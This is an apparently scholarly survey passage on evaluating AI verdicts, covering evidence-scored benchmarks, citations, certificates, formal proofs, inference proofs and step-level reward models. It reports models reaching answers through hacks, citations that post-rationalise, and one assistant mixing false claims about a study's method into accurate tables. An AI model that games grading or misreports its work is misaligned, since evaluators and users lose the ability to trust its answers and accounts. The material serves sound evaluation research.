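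Error rates from one set of problems may not hold for another. The same panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. An evaluator who assumed the 17% rate would reject a check that rarely flags sound solutions to such problems.

The value of $r$ needs care too, because the share of verdicts that a check flags is not the share that have a faulty route. If the panel did wrongly flag 17% of GPT-5.5's sound answers, the true share of hacks behind a flag rate of 21% would be

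$$r = \frac{0.21 - 0.17}{0.61 - 0.17} \approx 0.09,$$

and $L$ would have to exceed 2.8 $K$ instead of 1.0 $K$. The real figure is uncertain, since Ren and colleagues measured the error rates on a sample that they had deliberately filled with suspicious solutions. An evaluator who wants to use the rule should first have people label a sample of the verdicts in question.

The rule also does not apply where the law gives someone a right to reasons, because the evaluator then has to supply them regardless of the balance of $L$ and $K$.

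### Holding people to account for process or outcome

The calculation assumes that checking the reasoning doesn't change the verdicts. But people who know they will have to justify their methods may judge differently. Psychologists have compared *process accountability*, where people expect to explain how they decided, with *outcome accountability*, where they answer only for their results.

Early laboratory results mostly favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects and improved the calibration of their probability estimates. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process also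 improved decisions about which projects to fund.

The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga ran three experiments in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue simply added its own amount, but not when the effect of one cue depended on the others. The researchers think having to justify the process helps people weigh cues analytically, which is the right approach only for the simpler tasks.

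In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) added a comparison with people who didn't have to justify anything. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from four features, such as leg length, over 250 practice trials with feedback. On 20 randomly chosen practice trials, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. The formula for how poisonous the bugs were multiplied features together in one experiment and only added them in the other.

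Having to give reasons didn't help in either task. In the test that followed the multiplying task, the typical error on the 50-point scale was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for the control group. In the adding task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Neither difference was good evidence of a real effect. Giving reasons didn't change people's strategies either, and only made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found an advantage for process accountability because outcome accountability made people perform worse. Their own experiment was mild, though. Participants gave few justifications, and all of them earned money for accuracy, so everyone was to some extent accountable for outcomes.

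Patil and colleagues give another reason to doubt the early results. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the experimenters valued their views. Those under outcome accountability often got only a bonus for accuracy. Respectful treatment could explain some of the difference in results.

### The case for judging by results

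People can judge well without being able to say how. In the multiplying task, some participants appeared to estimate a bug's toxicity from its resemblance to bugs they remembered, while others appeared to weigh the features one by one. Those who relied on memory had no rule to state, but they made smaller errors, averaging 5.0 against 6.2 in the control group. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen a task that suited memory, so this doesn't show that memory is better in general. They also found that the amount of information in people's justifications was unrelated to their accuracy.

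Process rules can also reward conformity. In most laboratory studies, participants didn't know what the evaluator would count as good reasoning, so they had reason to consider the question from several sides. But organisations usually tell people which procedures they approve of. Patil and colleagues warn that employees may then follow the approved procedure because it is easy to defend, even when it is defective. A rubric for marking an AI system's reasoning has the same weakness if it gives credit for using the expected method.

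A geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015 tested the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period. The organisers trained volunteers in good forecasting practice and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half the process score came from habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of each forecaster's written reasons.

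The tournament measured error on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The average forecast of the outcome group scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group, and the gap between outcome and process widened over time. Differences between individual forecasters in the groups were smaller. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of viewings of the process group's explanations and 8.2% of viewings of the outcome group's, but those who changed improved by about the same amount in both cases. Judging by results suited this setting because forecasters answered many questions and soon learned how they had done. A lender can't learn this way if it never sees what happens to the applicants it rejects.

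These experiments concern people, who care about how others see them. For language models, the nearest equivalent is an instruction that the method counts. Ren and colleagues tested four such instructions with three models on hard math, physics and chemistry problems, and let the models decline any problem they couldn't solve rigorously. The strictest instruction required models to plan in advance and label each key step as derived or guessed. This instruction cut the share of hacked solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, but accuracy also fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems.

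Most of the lost accuracy had come from hacks, but the instruction also reduced the share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks, from 34.7% to 31.3% overall and from 26.7% to 20.9% in physics. A milder version stated the grading rule and allowed enumeration where it was a legitimate method. With it, hacks fell to 12.6% and the share of correct, unhacked answers held steady at 35.1%. The judges and the instructions drew on the same expert labels, so hacks may have fallen partly because the solutions looked more like derivations to those judges.

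## Requiring evidence that can be checked with the verdict

Even when a model is told that its method counts, someone still has to judge the method afterwards. An evaluator can instead refuse credit for any verdict without evidence, and can require evidence that is easy to check, from a cited sentence to a proof that a program checks line by line. Stronger evidence is harder to fake but available for fewer verdicts. Hardly any essay mark could come with a proof, for example, although almost any claim about a document can come with a citation.

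### Labels that count only with their evidence

Fact-checking benchmarks have scored systems on their evidence as well as their verdicts since 2018. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that people wrote by rewording facts from Wikipedia, sometimes changing their meaning. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For a supported or refuted claim, it must also return the Wikipedia sentences that justify the label. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one stating that the county is the most populous. A system that returns only one of them gets no credit for the claim, even if its label is correct.

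Let $C_i$ be 1 if the label on claim $i$ is correct. Let $E_i$ be 1 if the returned sentences include a complete set of evidence, or if the claim is one that Wikipedia doesn't settle. The *FEVER score* over $n$ claims is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i E_i.$$

Thorne and colleagues' first system got 50.91% of the labels right but scored 31.87% under this rule, because more than a third of its correct labels came without adequate evidence.

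A competition that summer attracted 23 teams. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the rule changed the ranking.

| Entry | Rank by FEVER score | Correct labels | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 1 | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| Papelo | 4 | 61.08% | 57.36% |
| Ohio State University | 7 | 50.12% | 43.42% |
| A withdrawn team | 22 | 57.32% | 22.89% |

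The withdrawn team would have come seventh on labels alone. It came 22nd because it rarely found the sentences that justified them.

The rule has a loophole because it requires no evidence for the label "not enough information." A third of the test claims had this label, so a program that gave it to every claim would have scored 33.33%, beating eight of the 23 teams. Systems can also pad their evidence with extra sentences. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) notes that a prediction may include at most five sentences, which limits padding but doesn't prevent it. Only 22% of the sentences returned by the second-placed team matched the annotators' evidence, but the team still got full credit whenever its sentences included a complete set of evidence.

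The rule also rejects good evidence that the annotators missed. Thorne and colleagues had experts search without a time limit and found that the ordinary annotators had recorded only 72% of the relevant sentences. After the competition, volunteers reread the evidence returned for 618 claims on which at least one system had lost credit. They found 308 sets of good evidence missing from the answer key, and 87 claims that were marked as lacking information even though Wikipedia settled them. The organisers had favoured claims that many systems failed, so the key as a whole was probably less faulty than this sample.

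### Judging evidence from the open web

FEVER's scorer only has to compare a system's sentences with a list. Evidence for a real news claim could come from any web page, so another program has to assess whether the system's evidence is equivalent to the evidence people found. The choice of that program can change which system wins. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints the results of a fact-checking competition under an old evidence scorer and a new one. The organisers' baseline came first of seven systems under the old scorer, with 0.50, and tied for last under the new one, with 0.20. The official winner would have come fifth under the old scorer.

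*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition on claims that combine a picture with text. A program that always answered "refuted" would have given the correct verdict on 78% of the test claims. But a verdict counted only if its evidence scored at least 0.3 out of 1, which made that strategy useless. Under this rule, the winning team scored 54.55%, compared with 11.36% for the baseline.

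However, the automatic evidence scorer agreed only weakly with people. Pairs of human raters judged how fully a system's evidence covered the reference evidence, and their ratings correlated at 0.50. The automatic scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.31, and at 0.06 for the winning team's evidence. That team submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images that the raters often thought unnecessary. An evaluator who sets a threshold on an automatic score should therefore have people rate a sample of evidence from each system, because a scorer that works for one system may fail for another.

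### Evidence that the system did not use

Even if the evidence scorer made no mistakes, a correct label with the right sentences would not establish that the label came from those sentences. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained classifiers that saw only the claim and no evidence. On FEVER, these classifiers did about as well as the best systems that read the evidence, because the wording of a claim often indicated its label. *FEVEROUS* (2021) reports that such a classifier is about 62% accurate on FEVER, where always choosing one label would give 33%. A program could guess the label from the wording, have a separate search component fetch matching sentences, and receive full credit.

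Evaluators can estimate how often a system could reach the correct verdict without evidence by running a classifier on the claims alone. On the dataset introduced in *FEVEROUS*, such a classifier scored 58%, against 56% for always giving the most common label, so the wording of the claims was little help in predicting the verdict. Other datasets still have this problem. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four datasets. On climate claims from social media, a model given only the claim had the highest accuracy, 61.8%. Two leading systems that searched for evidence did worse than a simple classifier based on the words in the claim. Poor search results were largely responsible, since replacing them with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across models.

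Citations in a model's answer have the same weakness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon.

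Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. An earlier version of the test, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), gave a rate of 57% for a different model. That version counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, so its rate is hard to compare with the others. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained by rewarding correct final answers. These models' citations moved about as often as those of the model they were trained from, so this training had not made the citations more dependable.

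### Receipts

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, distinguishes a citation from a *receipt*. A citation is a pointer the model supplies. A receipt is a pointer that a third party can follow to a fixed copy of the document to confirm that the document supports the statement. A citation to a database that the reader can't open is therefore not a receipt.

Sánchez wrote an archive of invented financial documents and 41 questions about it, and gave them to one leading model from each of six laboratories. The models had to give a confidence level with each answer and list the files they used. They answered every question three times with only the relevant documents available, and three times with the whole archive. Searching the whole archive lowered the accuracy of all six models by 4 to 18 points and made each correct answer up to seven times as expensive.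 But two questions conflicted with their source documents, and without them only two of the six drops in accuracy were clearly larger than chance would explain.

These accuracy figures count an answer as correct whether or not the listed files supported it, so they can't be used to estimate how many correct answers lacked support. A rule like FEVER's would have provided that estimate. A stronger reason to require receipts is that a model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98, but only about 82% of those were right.

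It also rests on an incident from when Claude Fable 5 was helping Sánchez prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables of results together with three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. One incident can't show how often this happens, but someone who had checked only the tables would have trusted the whole response, which is why each statement needs its own receipt.

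Sánchez's review of the marking found that one answer key required a detail the question had not asked for. Of 36 answers, 12 passed, all from the three models that included the detail anyway. An evaluator who requires evidence has to ask for it in the question, or the score will partly measure which models guessed the requirement.

### Certificates

A person or program must still judge whether a cited passage supports a verdict. A certificate doesn't require that judgement, because a simple program can check it mechanically.

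George Necula (1997) developed an influential version of the idea in *Proof-Carrying Code*, for computers that have to run software from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read, and the software's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The receiving computer works out from the program what needs proving, checks the proof, and can then run the program without monitoring it. The owner doesn't need to know or trust the supplier, and if someone tampers with the program, either the proof fails or the altered program is still safe. Checking the proof is quick, even when writing it is slow, and the checker is small enough for people to inspect. The proof covers only the safety policy, so a program that passes can still calculate the wrong answer.

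*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes algorithms that return a witness, or piece of evidence, with each answer. A separate checker uses the witness to confirm that the answer is right. Users then have to trust the checker but not the main program, which may be long and full of bugs.

Suppose five guests, A to E, will sit at two tables, and the host wants to separate four pairs: A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E. Mathematicians would draw the guests as points, join each of these pairs with a line, and ask whether the graph is *two-colourable*, meaning that the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. The program outputs yes and a seating plan with A, C and E at one table and B and D at the other. The checker goes through the four pairs and confirms that the plan separates each one.

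Now the host adds a fifth pair, E and A. The program answers no and supplies the loop A–B–C–D–E–A as evidence, since listing every plan that fails would take too long for a large party. The checker confirms that each neighbouring pair in the loop is on the host's list and that the loop has an odd number of links, here five. This proves that no plan works, because guests around the loop have to alternate between the two tables, and after five changes A would have to sit at both.

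One procedure produces both kinds of certificate. The program seats one guest, puts everyone who must be apart from that guest at the other table, and does the same for each newly seated guest, recording which guest led to which. It starts again with any group of guests it hasn't reached. If no two guests who must be apart end up at the same table, the result is a seating plan. If two do, the program traces both back to the guest where their chains meet, after $a$ steps for one and $b$ for the other. The two guests are at the same table, so $a$ and $b$ are both even or both odd, and $a+b$ is even. The link between the two guests closes a loop of $a+b+1$ links, which is an odd number.

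The checker has no information about how the program reached its answer. A faulty program that answered no by mistake, and then found a genuine odd loop, would pass. This doesn't harm the host, since the loop proves the answer. Wrong-route verdicts can thus go undetected, but the certificate makes them harmless to people who need only the verdict, as the list of six consecutive primes did for someone who wanted the factors.

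Requiring checkable evidence can do less for people who care whether verdicts are reached on permitted grounds. A lender's software could attach to every approval a proof that the applicant met the published criteria, and still refuse every applicant over sixty. Requiring proofs for refusals too would expose this, but only if the criteria are exact enough to settle every case.

### Certificates from logic solvers

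Logic solvers determine whether a long list of conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use them to search for faults in chip designs, for example. If the conditions can all hold, the solver can supply values that satisfy them. Otherwise, it can supply a log of deductions, each following from earlier ones, that ends in a contradiction. A small program then checks each step in the log.

A certificate for a "no" answer can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a solver to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. Listing the two groups is enough to certify the first result, while the proof of the second filled about 200 terabytes.

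The log certifies the answer only for the conditions the solver received. If the original problem was translated incorrectly, the certificate will still pass, but the answer may be wrong. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) describe a system in which a language model outlines a proof and outside solvers fill in steps, each with a certificate. They warn that the software translating steps for the solvers is a common source of subtle errors, and recommend keeping it small and testing it heavily.

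### Certificates for parts of a model's answer

Parts of a language model's answer can carry certificates, even though most such answers are not graphs or lists of conditions. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a scheme for statistics. The application retrieves official figures as records, each with an identifier, indicator, country, year and value. When the model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of the record the number came from. The software that displays the answer compares the number with that record and puts a mark beside the number if they match. The model can't produce the mark, even by writing "verified", and a number without an identifier never gets one.

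In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%. Whether a model's answer of 6% should pass depends on the chosen policy. A strict policy rejects it, while one that allows rounding to the nearest whole number accepts it. The rounding policy rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it would even accept 6.4%, which also rounds to 6.

The mark also covers only the number. If the model wrote that unemployment in the Philippines was 5.7% and attached the record for growth, the number would pass because the values match. A reader would have to open the record to notice the error. Solatorio acknowledges that readers may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer, including reasoning that nobody has checked.

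Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, extends certificates to other calculations that surround a language model. In one example, a medical tool splits its recommendation into separate claims and reports that 95% of them, by weight, have support. However, the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug. A score that only adds up support does not show this contradiction. Koomullil's method records whether the retrieved documents support each claim, contradict it, do both or do neither. It blocks the answer if contradicted claims carry too much weight, and issues a certificate that their total weight was calculated correctly.

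Another model still decides whether a document contradicts a claim. The certificate lists that decision as an assumption, so if the model is mistaken, the certificate passes even though the conclusion is wrong. To test the whole system, Koomullil planted contradictions in answers to questions from a public benchmark. The system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. These results come from the final version of a test that Koomullil had revised several times, and planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones.

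Koomullil also tried this with AI agents that act on files. A program checked each proposed action against written conditions before allowing it. It stopped 67% of the planted unsafe actions and blocked no harmless ones. It missed the other unsafe actions because the conditions didn't cover them. A list of forbidden commands stopped 28%. Koomullil intends such certificates for uses where an error costs about ten times as much as the checking.

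An essay's mark has no certificate of this kind, because no simple program can confirm that an essay deserves 7 out of 10, but parts of the grader's rationale can have one. An evaluator could require the grader to quote the passage that earned each point, and a program could confirm that each passage is in the essay and that the points add up to 7. This would catch invented quotations and bad arithmetic, but not a grader that chose 7 because of the essay's length and then looked for seven passages to quote.

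### Formal proof

Lean is a language in which people and models write mathematics for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every inference follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. The kernel's acceptance is the strongest available evidence that written reasoning is valid, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to confirm that it is complete, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing argument while they work on the rest, and lets them add their own axioms. For Koomullil's certificates to pass, the kernel must accept them, and a printed list of everything they depend on must contain no "sorry" and no undeclared assumption.

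Neither test can establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Someone who asks for two different natural numbers with a difference of zero expects to hear that there are none. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof that 3 and 5 are an answer. People have to catch such errors by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. They can also test the statement on a few cases with known answers. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so formal proof still saves work.

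The theorem in the code may also differ from the one in the paper. If a paper with a complete Lean proof contains a sign error, the kernel can't have accepted the faulty step, so the code must prove a different statement or reach the same result by a different argument. An evaluator who receives a paper with code should therefore compare the two theorems, and not assume that the code verifies every line of the paper.

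Full formalisation takes a lot of work, and semi-formal witnesses such as Theoria's are a compromise that takes less. Like other certificates, a Lean proof can establish that an answer is correct without showing that the method used to find it was legitimate. Ren and colleagues could still classify the search for the six consecutive primes as a hack, even given a complete Lean proof that the primes have the right product.

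### Proof that a particular model produced the verdict

Someone who sends a question to a commercial model can't tell which model answered it. The company could have substituted a cheaper one, in which case an earlier evaluation of the advertised model would be irrelevant. A cryptographic proof of inference can rule out such a substitution.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system. The operator publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's internal numbers, or weights. Each response then comes with a proof that the committed model produced exactly that text from exactly that prompt. Ordinary models round their calculations slightly differently on different hardware, which would make an exact proof impossible, so Sable uses a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers.

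For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across all tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text.

The whole-number model also differs from the original. On a standard sample of text, the two models gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a broad test of knowledge. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so evaluators should test that version.

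Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, so companies that keep their weights secret can't use them. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the response, while a Sable proof covers all of it.

A proof of this kind confirms that the model carried out every calculation in the route, but not that the reasoning is sound. If the model that answered 12 for 15% of 80 had supplied one, the proof would confirm that this model wrote that 80 × 0.2 = 12. Such a proof is useful because it connects other evidence to the system in use. A regulator who has audited a lender's model can confirm that the same model decided a given case. The proof also establishes which prompt the model received, so the regulator can check whether it included the applicant's age.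 Even if it didn't, the model may have inferred the age from something else, such as the year the applicant left school.

### Training models to write solutions that can be checked

Language models will still do most of their reasoning in ordinary prose. Researchers have tried to make that prose easier to check by training models in *prover-verifier games*. A prover writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution's answer is right. Sometimes the prover's task is instead to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Over several rounds, the verifier learns to resist misleading solutions, and the honest prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can follow.

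Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define the goal precisely. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's estimate that the answer is right. The prover's solutions are *checkable* if some verifier meets two conditions for every problem:

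$$c(x,\pi(x))=1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi(x))=1,$$
$$c(x,z')=0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,z')=0 \quad \text{for every possible solution } z'.$$

The verifier must accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is right and reject any wrong answer, however persuasive the text.

Both conditions concern the final answer. If the prover reaches the right answer by invalid steps, the first condition requires the verifier to accept it. Training may still discourage bad reasoning, because steps that could equally well lead to a wrong answer are poor evidence for a right one. But the game rewards the verifier for detecting wrong verdicts, so an evaluator can't assume that it will also detect correct verdicts reached by invalid steps.

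The training can also lower accuracy. Kim and Lee report that in a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained in such a game solved 60% of grade-school math problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax". The gap was larger in Kim and Lee's own experiment, where the figures were 22.3% and 57.0%. Their models were small and old, and they note that the prover in the game could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the loss.

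Their remedy is to divide the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. Together they scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

The translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not its reasoning. If the solver guessed, the translator can still earn its reward by writing a derivation of the guessed answer that is valid but not faithful to what the solver did. That may be enough for someone who needs a reliable answer and an argument for it, but it would mislead anyone who took the translated solution as evidence of how the solver works. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

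## Marking each step of the reasoning

When reasoning comes without a certificate, an evaluator can still judge it step by step, as a teacher marks a worked solution. To do this for thousands of solutions, someone has to decide where each step begins and ends, who or what labels it, and how to combine the labels into a judgement of the whole solution.

### Splitting a solution and labelling its steps

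In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line, which made its solutions easy to split. Zheng and colleagues couldn't control the formatting of the solutions in ProcessBench. Some models broke lines so often that a step contained only part of an inference, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. The team removed the breaks and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps. That model occasionally altered the content, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. Step size matters because a label applies to the whole step, so a marker who rejects a ten-line paragraph hasn't shown which line is wrong.

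Lightman and colleagues hired people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, and they stopped at the first negative step. After a mistake, it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution wrongly finds that x is 2, a later line that doubles it to 4 is good algebra on a false number. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

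Expert labels are expensive, and experts disagree. ProcessBench's annotators had reference solutions, but on the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, the first three experts still agreed on only 47.8% of the solutions ultimately marked as containing an error, compared with 80.1% of those marked as error-free.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes how to label steps without human annotators. A program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the result matches the known answer. If six of eight results match, the step scores 0.75. Training on such labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition mathematics.

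This method misses nearly all wrong-route verdicts. In the solution that began 15% of 80 with "80 × 0.2 = 12", almost every continuation from that line would reach the correct answer, 12, so the false line would score close to 1. The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model may recover from a step that a weak one can't. Zheng and colleagues raise both problems.

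A language model can also supply the labels itself. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did this without human labels or known answers. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a model gave to each sign. If $p_t$ is the probability of a plus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$\log(1-p_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t.$$

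They then trained a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps, to pick positions with high scores. Scoring several solutions together gave a better training signal than scoring each alone. The trained model located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the original model when the original scored solutions one at a time. But the signal comes from the model's own judgements, so any error it makes consistently will end up in the labels.

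### From step scores to one score

Suppose a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct in two four-step solutions.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A scores higher on the minimum because its weakest step is stronger. B scores higher on the product, which estimates the chance that every step is correct, because A has four slightly doubtful steps. The same numbers also show where to look for a mistake in B. The chance that its first error is at step 3 is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.20, and the chance for any other step is no more than 0.01.

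Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Four steps that score 0.95 each give a product of 0.81, and eight give 0.66. This hardly mattered when Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of many solutions. The chosen answer was right 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. It matters more to an evaluator who rejects everything below a fixed score. With a cut-off of 0.75, an evaluator using the product rejects A, while one using the minimum accepts both.

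Both rules treat an error as permanent, even if a later step corrects it. Suppose step 3 contains a slip that step 4 puts right, and the four steps score 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 and 0.99. The minimum and the product are both about 0.10. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it introduces an error into sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs an earlier error. The chance $g_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

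$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

In the example, $g$ falls to about 0.10 after step 3. If step 4 has a 95% chance of repairing an error and a 1% chance of introducing one, $g$ recovers to 0.95.

Gan and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. For the larger set, they treated a right answer as a sign that the reasoning was sound by the end. If a solution reached the right answer by luck, the model could therefore learn to credit it with correcting an error that it never corrected. To reduce this risk, they used solutions that an AI judge had already filtered.

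### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

*Outcome supervision* trains or scores a model by its final answer alone, while *process supervision* does so by each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school mathematics. They measured final-answer error (a wrong result) and trace error (a mistake in the written reasoning). Outcome supervision kept final-answer error low with few labels, but keeping trace error low required process supervision or an approximation of it. They recommend outcome supervision where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process supervision otherwise. Education is one of their examples of a field where the steps themselves matter.

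Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder problems with models built from GPT-4, and process supervision did better even when judged by final answers. They trained an outcome model to predict whether a solution's answer was right and a process model to predict whether each step was right. A separate model then wrote many solutions to each problem, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked the answer. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process model picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it picked a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

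This comparison was uneven because the outcome model learned from over ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the labellers had worked mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier process model had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Some models received a label for each step, some received a single label recording whether the large model rated every step acceptable, and others received a single label recording whether the final answer matched the answer key.

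Step labels gave the best results and the answer key the worst. The researchers attribute the gap between the two single-label versions to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which count as good under the answer key. They consider the large model's single label the more relevant outcome baseline because they think the mathematics problems exaggerate the answer key's weakness, but they invite readers to judge. Process supervision has a smaller but still clear advantage over that baseline.

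All these tests counted right answers, so they don't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound. The training data also has few examples of correct answers reached through bad steps, since only about 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K reached the right answer at all.

The process model could also miss a plausible error. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from a bag of five differently coloured balls into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up the same. The solution gave 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it did not account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and the process model did not detect the mistake.

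### A theorem about outcome supervision

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, dispute the idea that learning from outcomes is inherently harder. In their setting, every step earns a reward that the learner can't see, and the outcome label is the sum of those rewards. The learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and picks the one whose sums best fit the observed totals. Suppose there are $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ (any way of choosing steps) satisfies

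$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of the policy's solutions, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average that the learned step rewards predict, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant. Once $n$ is large enough, an algorithm that needs step rewards can use the learned ones. If $C$ stays the same, the bound requires eight times as many solutions when the number of steps doubles. Outcome supervision may therefore need more data, but not exponentially more.

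The condition concerns $C$, which measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a particular step from a particular position and how often the data contains that step. For example, if a solution has ten steps with two options each and the data chooses at random, a policy that always makes the same choices takes each of its steps twice as often as the data does, so $C$ is 2. But the data contains the policy's full sequence only once in 1,024 solutions, so the ratio for full sequences is 1,024. The usual view was that outcome supervision had to depend on this much larger ratio.

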